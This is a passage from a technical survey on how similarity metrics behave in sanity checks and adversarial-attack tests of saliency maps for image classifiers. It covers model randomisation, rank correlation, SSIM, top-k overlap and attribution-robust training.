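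Some of the increase is automatic, because a larger neighbourhood can never lower the similarity score of two maps, as Kamath and colleagues prove. A larger neighbourhood also raises the chance level, especially for grainy maps. If the top 1,000 pixels are scattered at random over a 224 × 224 map, their 3 × 3 neighbourhoods cover about 17% of it and their 5 × 5 neighbourhoods about 40%. Two unrelated maps of this kind would therefore score about 0.17 and 0.40 with these neighbourhoods, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary overlap. If the top pixels form one disc, a 5 × 5 neighbourhood adds only a thin rim and the chance level stays below 3%. The higher scores show that the ordinary overlap misses near matches, but how much agreement they indicate depends on how scattered the top pixels are.

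Before ranking the pixels for Spearman correlation, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over its neighbourhood. On the shifted noise, each 3 × 3 average shares six of its nine pixels with the average next to it, so the correlation between the averaged scores is 2/3. For Gaussian noise, this raises Spearman correlation from 0 to about 0.65, and 5 × 5 averages raise it to about 0.79. Two unrelated noise maps still have an expected correlation of 0 after averaging, but the correlation varies more from pair to pair because neighbouring averages share pixels, which leaves fewer independent scores in each map.

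## Experiments that replace the network's weights with random ones

When researchers compare two saliency maps from a real network, they usually don't know how much of the explanation has really changed. They can reduce that uncertainty by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and comparing the saliency maps for the same image before and after. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. When Adebayo and colleagues ran this experiment in 2018, Spearman correlation and SSIM led to opposite conclusions about two popular attribution methods.

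### How the test works

The model randomisation test starts with a trained network, an image and the saliency map for one class. The experimenter replaces the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random ones, recomputes the map for the same image and class, and scores its similarity to the original. The experimenter then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until the whole network is random. Another version randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others.

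In these experiments, low similarity is the desired result, the reverse of a stability test. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. One example from Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained on X-rays of children's bones. The Guided Backpropagation maps from this network and from a copy with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so they would not help an engineer debug the trained network.

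*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, so passing the test proves less than failing it. For example, a method that returned fresh random noise for every network would pass.

### Four scores and a split verdict

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, by randomising its layers in 17 blocks. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes). They compared saliency maps using four similarity measures: Spearman correlation on signed values, Spearman correlation on absolute values, SSIM, and a gradient-histogram score. For the histogram score, they divided each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, recorded the edge directions in each cell, and correlated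 the resulting histograms. They computed SSIM and the histogram score only for ImageNet, because both suit natural images better than digits.

The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, so these methods failed the test, while the plain gradient passed. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the scores disagreed. Signed Spearman correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but absolute-value Spearman, SSIM and the histogram score all stayed high. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks had become random.

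Adebayo and colleagues trace the disagreement to the input image, which both methods multiply by a term that depends on the network. In a linear network with $S = \sum_j w_j x_j$, the gradient map is the list of weights, so random weights turn it into white noise. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives pixel $j$ the score $w_j x_j$, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image.

A two-pixel example shows why the sign matters so much. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 1 and the other 0.1, and each pixel's score is its brightness multiplied by its own random weight, drawn from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero. The brighter pixel gets the higher absolute score about 94% of the time, whatever network the weights belong to. It gets the higher signed score only half the time, because its weight is as likely to be negative as positive. Ranking pixels by absolute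 score therefore keeps much of the image's brightness pattern, which is lost when they are ranked by signed score.

This doesn't explain the high SSIM, which Adebayo and colleagues computed on signed maps. Two properties of the formula described earlier may be responsible. The minus signs can cancel when a whole window changes sign, and the stabilising constants raise the score where both maps are close to zero. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

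Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the image's contribution more directly in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They ran the test on an Inception network with ordinary Integrated Gradients and with a version that leaves out the multiplication by the image. Without the multiplication, SSIM was almost half as high. Spearman correlation fell close to zero for both versions once the last layer was random, and stayed there. The image therefore accounted for a large part of the SSIM but had no visible effect on the rank correlation. The results cover only ten images and one type of network, but they independently reproduce the disagreement between the two metrics.

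The same researchers found no such difference in a language model that classified film reviews. Adding up each word's scores cancelled most of the input's contribution, so the cosine similarity between the explanations fell close to zero with and without the multiplication. They recommend computing explanations both ways to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

For Grad-CAM, the disagreement is between visual inspection and SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues judge that it passes because its maps visibly changed. Yet it is at the top of their SSIM plot with Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed, so it would have failed too if they had used SSIM alone. Its SSIM is probably high because their 5 × 5 window is too small to capture the broad shapes in an enlarged Grad-CAM map.

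### What the calibration leaves out

In an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues calculated the four scores for unrelated maps. Besides the comparison of gradient maps with noise described earlier, they compared Integrated Gradients and gradient times input with random noise. All four scores were again within 0.005 of zero. The highest score for any pair of unrelated maps was 0.078, the histogram score between two maps of uniform noise.

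This rules out the possibility that the score is high for any pair of arrays. But noise is the wrong comparison for these two methods, because a noise map has no trace of the image. Two Integrated Gradients maps of one photograph both contain the photograph, even if their networks have nothing in common. The relevant chance level is the similarity between maps that two unrelated networks produce for the same image, which can be far above zero.

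In the main text of their paper, Adebayo and colleagues describe multiplying an image by each of two independent random arrays, used in place of the gradients from two networks. They report that the image's structure dominated the products, especially when much of the image was empty.

### Hidden signs and shared zeros

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an earlier workshop version of the experiment. They argued that its high rank correlations came from taking absolute values and from counting pixels whose score is zero by definition. They examined only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, and said they were not defending the method as trustworthy.

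When Sundararajan and Taly plotted positive and negative scores separately, the scores for parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the layers became random. Taking absolute values hides these switches. With signed scores, the average Spearman correlation over 50 digits fell to 0.0.

The zeros come from the factor $x_j - b_j$ in the formula for Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero from any network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. In maps of absolute values, these pixels tie for the lowest rank. Sundararajan and Taly simulated the effect with pairs of random positive vectors of 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image. When half the entries were set to zero in both vectors, the rank correlation was already above 0.8.

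They don't give a formula, but one follows from the textbook rule for ties. Let $z$ be the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, and divide all ranks by the number of pixels so that they run from 0 to 1. The zeros share the average rank $z/2$, and the other pixels have ranks spread evenly between $z$ and 1, with an average of $(1+z)/2$. The gap between the two groups is the same in both maps and contributes $z(1-z)/4$ to the covariance. The order among the non-zero pixels is unrelated, so it contributes nothing to the covariance, but it adds $(1-z)^3/12$ to each map's variance. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

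$$\rho = \frac{z(1-z)/4}{z(1-z)/4+(1-z)^3/12} = \frac{3z}{3z+(1-z)^2}$$

If the non-zero pixels have a rank correlation of $r$ among themselves, the numerator becomes $3z + r(1-z)^2$. The correlation for a given $z$ is therefore lowest when $r = -1$, which means the non-zero pixels are in exactly opposite order.

| Share of pixels that are zero in both maps | $\rho$ if the other pixels are unrelated | $\rho$ if the other pixels are in reverse order |
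|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

When 80% of the pixels are zero, the absolute-value rank correlation can't fall below 0.97, however the saliency values on the digit change. This matches the values of nearly 1.0 in the original experiment.

The same zeros don't raise the rank correlation of signed maps if at least one of the maps has as many positive scores as negative ones. The zeros are then in the middle of that map's ranking, so the gap between them and the other pixels adds nothing to the covariance. If the non-zero scores are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 even when 80% of the pixels are black. A pair of digit maps can therefore have a rank correlation of 0.98 with absolute values and 0 with signed values.

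Sundararajan and Taly also computed the absolute-value correlation over non-zero pixels only. It dropped sharply when they randomized the output layer but then levelled off at around 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from pixel brightness, which multiplies the scores from both networks, as in the two-pixel example. To check this, they replaced the network's part of the formula with random numbers and compared pairs of the resulting maps. The average correlation was 0.424, which is the chance level that the calibration against noise could not provide. For these maps, a correlation of 0.42 therefore means that nothing from the trained network remains, even though it would normally count as moderate agreement.

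Zeros can cause the opposite problem in stability tests. Suppose a small change makes every black pixel slightly brighter but leaves the scores of the digit's pixels the same. The black pixels, which had tied at zero, now have tiny scores in an essentially random order. The Spearman correlation between the maps before and after is $\sqrt{1-z^3}$, which is 0.70 when 80% of the pixels are black ($z = 0.8$). This holds for both signed and absolute scores. The correlation has dropped by 0.30 because the ties have disappeared, even though the explanation of the digit is unchanged.

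All the similarity measures also miss changes in the overall size of the attributions. The Integrated Gradients attributions for an image add up to the difference between the image's class score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and Taly found that this sum approached zero as the network became random, because the network no longer favoured the original class. Ranking the attributions removes this information, and so does rescaling each map to a fixed range before computing SSIM.

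### Why noise passes the test

Even with signed scores and no shared zeros, similarity can be low either because the explanation changed with the weights or because the maps are noisy. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* proves that the usual similarity scores can't distinguish these two causes. Its theorem that noise minimises SSIM assumes fixed means in each patch and non-negative covariance. A companion theorem shows that if the covariance between the ranks is non-negative, the lowest possible Spearman correlation is 0, which maps with unrelated ranks reach.

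The supplement incorrectly adds that the covariance of the ranks is non-negative exactly when the covariance of the scores is. The earlier maps with the same hot spot and a reversed background are a counterexample, because their scores can have a strongly positive covariance while their Spearman correlation is −0.88. The theorem still holds, but one has to check its condition on the ranks.

Noise can help a method pass the randomization test. Suppose a method's map is a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the weights. The method correctly fails, with a similarity of 1. Now add independent noise with the same variance as the pattern, drawn afresh for each network, so that two maps share half their variance. If the maps have equal means, SSIM without its constants is about 0.5, and for normally distributed scores Spearman correlation is 0.48. The noise roughly halves both measures, although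 the method is still insensitive to the weights.

Real gradient maps contain much of this noise. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies so erratically from one input to the next that it statistically resembles noise, an effect called gradient shattering. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, this is why gradient methods get the best results in the test. Switching to squared error doesn't fix the problem. If two maps are scaled to an average squared score of 1 and have means near zero and non-negative covariance, the squared error between them can be at most about 2. The paper reports values close to 2 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

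A different kind of test reverses the ranking of the methods. The paper replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. Confidence should fall quickly if the map marks what the network relies on. Guided Backpropagation, which does poorly in the randomisation test, clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on three networks. Blurred patches produce unnatural images, and the paper acknowledges that this test is imperfect too. Still, the reversal makes it hard to treat lower similarity after randomisation as a sign of a better method.

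### How much a faithful map should change

The original test treats zero similarity as ideal, but randomizing the weights near the output leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more similar.

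Strong signals tend to survive as well. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* considers a unit that receives two groups of inputs, with every input in one group at least $K$ times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is at most

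$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of large and small inputs. For equal numbers and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. Regions that excite the lower layers strongly will therefore usually dominate the map after the upper layers become random.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In the paper's experiments, randomising a single layer of such a network left its class scores clearly correlated with the original scores. The network had partly kept its behaviour, so an accurate explanation had to keep part of its pattern. The paper concludes that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

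The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested networks on images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label. The trained networks' maps highlighted that object and looked clearly different from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with a single object, maps from trained and random networks may highlight the same thing because there is little else to highlight.

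### What the noise result means for stability

High similarity is good in a stability test, so noise makes a method look worse, whereas in the randomisation test it makes the method look better. In the model with equal parts pattern and noise, Spearman correlation would also be 0.48 in a stability test if each image produced new noise. The method would then appear to respond strongly to the weights in the randomisation test and appear unstable in the stability test. The same noise would produce both results, so they are not independent evidence about the method.

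The theorems give no reason to disregard the low stability score, since the two maps visibly highlight different pixels. They only mean that a low score doesn't show whether the important region has moved or whether noise covers a region that has stayed in place.

The theorems also don't imply that noise can make explanations look stable, because independent noise pushes signed Spearman correlation towards 0. Noise alone therefore can't produce a high value in a large map with few ties. This is less certain for SSIM, whose constants can raise the score, and for absolute-value Spearman, which can rise when both maps have zeros in the same places.

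A high SSIM between two saliency maps can come from the image rather than the network. In a stability test, the image barely changes, and any method that multiplies by the image carries it into both maps. SSIM between Integrated Gradients maps stayed high even when all the network's weights were replaced with random ones, so a high SSIM after a slight change to the image is weak evidence that the network's contribution stayed the same. One remedy is to compare the stability score with a reference, the SSIM between the trained network's map and a random network's map for the same image. If the reference is 0.7, a stability score of 0.75 is hardly better than the image alone would produce.

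In both tests, whether to keep the sign depends on the method. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) take absolute values for SmoothGrad and for plain gradient maps that are meant to show only how sensitive the output is to each pixel. They keep the sign for methods such as Integrated Gradients, where it separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

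### Later versions of the test

The same paper proposes two fixes. One, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image before computing SSIM. In the pattern-and-noise model, averaging 50 maps with independent noise would raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.98 and show that the method ignores the weights.

The effect on real maps was smaller. With 50 copies, SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods and barely changed for Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap between any two methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, two standard image networks. So noise explains part of the difference between the methods, though apparently not most of it. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the attribution method, and that removing it first may give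 an unrepresentative result. This objection is even stronger for stability, because users who look at a single unaveraged map see the noise.

Their other repair, Efficient MPRT, does without a similarity score. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and highest when they spread evenly over all of them. With $e$ for the map from the trained network and $\hat e$ for the map from the fully random one, the result is

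$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A faithful method should give a positive $q$, since a random network's output is more disordered and its explanation should be too. Noise no longer gets an automatic advantage, because a map of uniform random scores fills all the bins about equally before and after randomization, leaving its entropy no room to rise. In the experiments, random maps consistently ranked lower than under the original test, though some real methods occasionally ranked below them. Guided Backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient methods.

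However, entropy can't replace the similarity scores in a stability test. It depends only on how many pixels have each saliency value, so if a map's only hot spot moves to the opposite corner, the entropy stays the same and $q$ is 0.

Hedström and colleagues then scored the reliability of each version from 0 to 1, with higher scores for results that stayed steady under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. Efficient MPRT had the highest average in nine of the 16 combinations of network, data and attribution methods, and Smooth MPRT had the highest in the other seven. But the averages lay between about 0.52 and 0.74, many of the differences were within the margin of error, and each revised test did worse than the original in four combinations.

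The order in which the layers were randomised also made a large difference. When Hedström and colleagues randomised from the bottom up, SSIM fell faster for every method and the methods' scores ended up closer together. Guided Backpropagation's maps, which had barely changed in the top-down version, now changed noticeably. Yet in both orders the networks' accuracy dropped to chance after the first layer was randomised, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much a network's saliency maps should change.

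*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) adapts the test to methods that report how uncertain each score is. It checks whether the uncertainty rises as the layers become random, so it too avoids comparing two maps with a similarity score.

Other recent studies still use correlations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports both absolute rank correlation and absolute Pearson correlation for the same maps, and the Pearson values are higher. A possible explanation is that a few strong scores persist while the order of the many weak ones changes, but the paper doesn't test this.

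*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses only Spearman correlation. The values ranged from −0.24 to 0.28 when it randomised layers from the top down, and from 0.10 to 0.92 when it randomised one layer at a time. The same method can therefore look highly sensitive or almost insensitive to the weights, depending on which layer is random. Without a second score or a measured chance level, it is hard to tell whether the low values reflect a changed explanation or noise.

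## Experiments that search for the most damaging small change

Unlike the model randomisation test, which keeps the image and changes the network, attack experiments keep the network and search for the small change to the image that most damages the saliency map. The changed image must look the same to a person, and the network must give it the same label. An attack shows what someone trying to mislead the map's users could achieve, whereas random noise shows what typically happens to the map.

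### How the search works

Ghorbani and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, set the search up as an optimisation problem. With $I(x)$ for the saliency map of image $x$, and $\delta$ for the change added to the image, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$$

among changes that keep the predicted label. $D$ measures how different the two maps are, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any colour value may change. The largest $\varepsilon$ they used was 8, on a scale from 0 to 255.

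Spearman correlation and top-k overlap stay constant until two pixels swap ranks and then jump, so they have no useful gradient and can't serve as $D$ directly. Ghorbani and colleagues used three smooth substitutes. The top-k attack lowers the combined score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by saliency, as far as possible. The targeted attack raises the combined score of a region chosen in advance.

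Each attack takes up to 300 small steps. Each step shifts every colour value by 0.5 in the direction that increases $D$, then trims any change larger than $\varepsilon$. The attack returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that still have the original label. It has to differentiate a map that is itself made of gradients, and the second derivative of a ReLU is zero. For ReLU networks, Ghorbani and colleagues therefore found the direction by replacing the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth version, and the resulting images also worked on the original network.

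They explain the attack's strength with a single unit, $S = g(w\cdot x)$, where $x$ is the image, $w$ is a list of weights and $g$ is a curved function. When the change to each input value has the same sign as its weight, the effects on $w\cdot x$ add up across the image, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel. For a 224 × 224 colour image with weights of equal size, the matched change moves $w\cdot x$ about 388 times as far as a typical random one.

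Yet this unit would pass every stability test described here. Its gradient map is $g'(w\cdot x)$ times $w$, so any change to the image multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Unless that factor is zero or negative, Spearman correlation, top-k overlap and SSIM after min-max normalisation all stay at 1. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its sum so that such rescaling doesn't count as a change, and they score the result by ranks and top pixels, which rescaling doesn't affect either. To change the ranking, an attack needs at least two units with different weights, so that it can alter how much each contributes to the map.

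The similarity an attack reaches is only an upper bound on the worst-case similarity, because a better search might find a more damaging change. Ruling that out requires a proof, and *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) seeks such guarantees for smoothed maps.

### What happened to 512 photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had classified correctly. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. As a baseline, they changed every pixel by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.

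With random changes alone at $\varepsilon$ = 8, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered both the overlap and the Spearman correlation much further, and by similar amounts. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. Results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, followed the same pattern, though its maps were more stable.

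The targeted attack has no averages because someone has to choose a region in each image. In one example, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the change, but the most salient area moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

### The target partly decides which score falls

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, used the same kind of attack on a photograph of a windflower. Only one of the top 1,000 pixels (0.1%) stayed in the top 1,000, whereas about 61 would stay by chance in a 128 × 128 image. Yet the Kendall correlation between the two maps was still 0.26. The attack was designed to push the original top pixels down the ranking, so the overlap could fall below chance, but its objective did not require reordering the remaining pixels.

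The gap was similar on average across their Flower test images. The overlap was 8%, close to chance, but the Kendall correlation was 0.50. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.69.

A targeted attack can produce an even wider gap. If it lifts a region covering a share $a$ of the image from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and leaves the order of the pixels otherwise unchanged, Spearman correlation is $\rho \approx 1-6a(1-a)$. When the region covers 5% of a 224 × 224 map, none of the original top 1,000 pixels remains in the top 1,000, yet the correlation is still 0.72. A mass-centre attack might succeed without changing the top pixels. Moving a tenth of the total saliency from faint pixels at the left edge to faint pixels at the right edge would shift the centre by about 22 pixels.

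Kamath and colleagues ran both attacks and the random baseline on Integrated Gradients maps. The average top-$k$ overlap was as follows, with $k = 100$ for the first two collections and $k = 1{,}000$ for the others.

| Images | Random change | Top-k attack | Mass-centre attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Flower | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
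| ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The top-k attack always lowers the overlap most, as expected, since that is its target. The mass-centre attack lowers it almost as much on ImageNet, in line with the earlier experiment, but slightly less than random noise does on Fashion MNIST. Someone who ran only the mass-centre attack on Fashion MNIST and reported only the overlap would conclude that the search had no more effect than random noise.

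### When random noise looks like an attack

Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k overlap penalises small local shifts so heavily that it makes random noise look like a strong attack.

The results on small images support them. One fixed random pattern, added to every MNIST digit, left an overlap of 0.59, about the same as the mass-centre attack. But the permitted change on MNIST was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easily visible, so this does not test imperceptible changes. On Flower and ImageNet, where $\varepsilon$ was 8 out of 255, both attacks reduced even the ordinary overlap far more than noise did. Ghorbani and colleagues had also noticed that random changes disturbed small pockets of high saliency but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

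Overlap and rank correlation can disagree about which maps are more fragile. In another run with random changes, the overlap was 0.75 on MNIST and 0.54 on Fashion MNIST, so the explanations for the digits seemed more stable. Spearman correlation was 0.53 on MNIST and 0.68 on Fashion MNIST, which suggests the opposite. The broken ties among black pixels probably explain part of this disagreement.

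### Counting near misses

The grid below shows how the neighbourhood versions of precision and recall treat local shifts. "Old" marks the top three pixels before the change, and "new" marks the top three after it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | · | · | · | · | · |
| **2** | · | old | old | old | · |
| **3** | · | · | new | new | · |
| **4** | · | · | · | · | · |
| **5** | · | · | · | · | new |

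The ordinary overlap is 0, because no cell is both old and new. With $w$ = 1, each pixel's neighbourhood is a 3 × 3 square. The square around the new pixel in row 3, column 3 contains all three old pixels, so precision, the share of old pixels with a new one nearby, is 1. For recall, we draw the squares around the old pixels. These contain the two new pixels in row 3 but not the one in the corner, so recall is 2/3. Precision alone would miss the new hot spot in the corner.

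In the experiments with Integrated Gradients, the tolerant scores were much higher than the ordinary overlap. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Images | Neighbourhood | Random change | Top-k attack | Mass-centre attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 0.98, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.62 | 0.96, 0.71 |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 × 3 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| Flower | 5 × 5 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.51, 0.41 | 0.67, 0.72 |
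| ImageNet | 7 × 7 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.21, 0.40 |

On ImageNet, noise now looks fairly mild, but the attacks still look severe. This supports the claim that noise mostly moves top pixels a short distance, and it means the attacks do more than that. Which attack looks worse depends on whether we use precision or recall. The mass-centre attack leaves only 21% of the old top pixels with a new one nearby, fewer than the top-k attack does, but more of its new top pixels lie near old ones. This could happen if the new top pixels cluster in one part of the old region.

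Kamath and colleagues prove that the neighbourhood averaging in their version of Spearman correlation never increases the squared distance between two maps. Averaging can still lower the rank correlation, because it also shrinks the differences within each map. If two maps share the same pixel noise but have faint slopes in opposite directions, averaging removes the shared noise and the correlation drops. In their experiments, though, the correlation rose with averaging on every dataset.

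They also propose spreading out the top pixels. A program picks the highest-scoring pixel, excludes its neighbourhood, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has picked $k$. For the attacked flower image described earlier, this raised the overlap from 0.14 to 0.22, and adding 5 × 5 neighbourhoods raised precision to 0.93 and recall to 0.95.

Much of that increase could come from chance. If 1,000 pixels are placed at random on a 128 × 128 image, their 5 × 5 neighbourhoods cover about 78% of it, and a rule that keeps the pixels apart increases the coverage. A recall of 0.95 is therefore less impressive than the rise from 0.14 suggests. The 7 × 7 neighbourhoods have the same problem even without the spreading rule, because 1,000 randomly placed neighbourhoods of that size cover about 62% of a 224 × 224 map.

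The attacks may also look weak under the tolerant scores because they weren't designed to lower those scores. Kamath and colleagues tried an attack aimed at their own precision score, but were surprised to find that it did less damage than the original attack on both ordinary overlap and precision. They infer that attacking tolerant scores may require fundamentally different ideas. A damaging change could still exist even if an attack fails to find one.

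### What a tolerance radius can hide

Allowing a tolerance of a few pixels can hide a short move that changes what the explanation is about. Suppose the top pixels form a line along the edge of a tumour, and after the change to the image they form a line one pixel to the right, along the wall of a blood vessel. The ordinary overlap is 0, but with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, precision and recall are both 1, the same as if the line had jittered along the tumour's edge.

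The risk depends on the size of the structures relative to the radius. In a 28-pixel-wide digit, one pixel can be enough to cross a narrow stroke, and it is proportionally the same distance as eight pixels in a 224-pixel-wide photograph. The MNIST results show how precision can mislead. After the top-k attack, precision was 0.94, so nearly every old top pixel still had a new one within one pixel. But recall was 0.62, so 38% of the new top pixels were more than one pixel away from any old one. Kamath and colleagues emphasise the high precision when they argue that the attack's effect is mostly local.

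A fixed radius can't show whether the top pixels shifted harmlessly within one structure or moved to another, because it doesn't take the image's content into account. That would require outlining the structures and checking whether the pixels stayed within the same one.

### Training networks for stable maps

Instead of changing the score, one can try to train a network whose maps resist the attack. Adversarial training does this indirectly, by training the network to keep its predictions the same throughout the neighbourhood of an image. At each step, it finds the nearby image $x'$ on which the network performs worst and trains on that image.

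Chen and colleagues add a direct penalty on changes to the explanation. With $\ell$ for the training loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the correct label, their IG-NORM method minimises

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}\sum_j\big|\mathrm{IG}_j(x,x')\big|$$

Here Integrated Gradients takes the original image $x$ as its baseline and divides the change in the loss between $x$ and the changed image $x'$ among the input values. The weight of the penalty is $\lambda$. Without the absolute values, the sum would be $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the expression would reduce to $\max\ell(x')$, the objective of adversarial training. With them, attributions of +5 and −5 add 10 to the penalty instead of canceling. A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, combines this penalty with adversarial training.

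They attacked the trained networks and reported the top-k overlap and Kendall correlation side by side.

| Images | Score | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | overlap | 47% | 63% | 71% | 72% |
| | Kendall | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | overlap | 39% | 46% | 59% | 72% |
| | Kendall | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | overlap | 54% | 69% | 75% | 74% |
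| | Kendall | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Flower | overlap | 8% | 56% | 65% | 66% |
| | Kendall | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Ordinary training gives the least stable maps by both scores, and the two scores give opposite orders for only three of the 24 pairs of training methods. Two of those three concern the main claim of Chen and colleagues, that their networks are consistently better than adversarially trained ones. On Fashion MNIST and Flower, IG-NORM beats adversarial training by 13 and 9 percentage points of overlap but has a slightly lower rank correlation. IG-NORM is therefore consistently better only by overlap, while IG-SUM-NORM is better on both scores throughout. A possible reason for IG-NORM's mixed results is that a few strong attributions can dominate the penalty, whereas the many faint pixels largely determine the rank correlation.

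The scores disagree much more about the datasets. With ordinary training, the overlap is almost six times as high on MNIST as on Flower, but the Kendall correlation on MNIST is less than half that on Flower.

Chen and colleagues dropped Spearman correlation because, on traffic signs and flowers, it was often too high to match what they saw, while Kendall's was lower. But Kendall's $\tau$ is normally lower for the same pair of rankings. In the random-change experiment on Flower, Kendall's averaged 0.83 and Spearman's averaged 0.96. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall value of 0.83 converts to a Spearman value of 0.96, so the gap is mostly a difference in scale.

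Later training methods penalise other measures of change. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) trains for a high cosine similarity, which treats two maps as vectors and compares their directions. A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a high rank correlation. The 16-pixel maps with the same hot spot and a reversed background have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a Kendall's $\tau$ of −0.1.

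A score's name doesn't guarantee its formula. The version of Kendall's correlation printed in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* counts a pair of pixels only if the one listed first has the higher score in both maps. A map whose scores rise in reading order would therefore get 0 when compared with itself. This is presumably a mistake in the text rather than the calculation the paper used. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) usefully also shows how much the overlap and Kendall correlation vary across all test images.

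The benefit of adversarial training is less clear on larger images. Kamath and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet after random changes. For Integrated Gradients, the overlap was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.19 with adversarial training. Recall with 7 × 7 neighbourhoods was 0.71 and 0.73 respectively, so the tolerance reversed the order, although the second difference is small. For DeepLIFT, adversarial training nearly doubled the overlap, from 0.29 to 0.56. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on large datasets, but this is true only of some attribution methods.

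How a network was trained also affects the result of an attack. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticizes tests based on adversarial attacks because their results depend on how well the network resists such attacks, and proposes comparing maps for inputs that the network treats as similar. A map may stay the same after an attack because of the network rather than the attribution method. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly point out that if an accurate map changes, the network is the cause.

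### Smoothing inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combine adversarial training with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter that blurs each feature map after the network's first block of layers. Another layer mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The researchers tested this combination on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 1,000 images per dataset that all the compared networks classified correctly.

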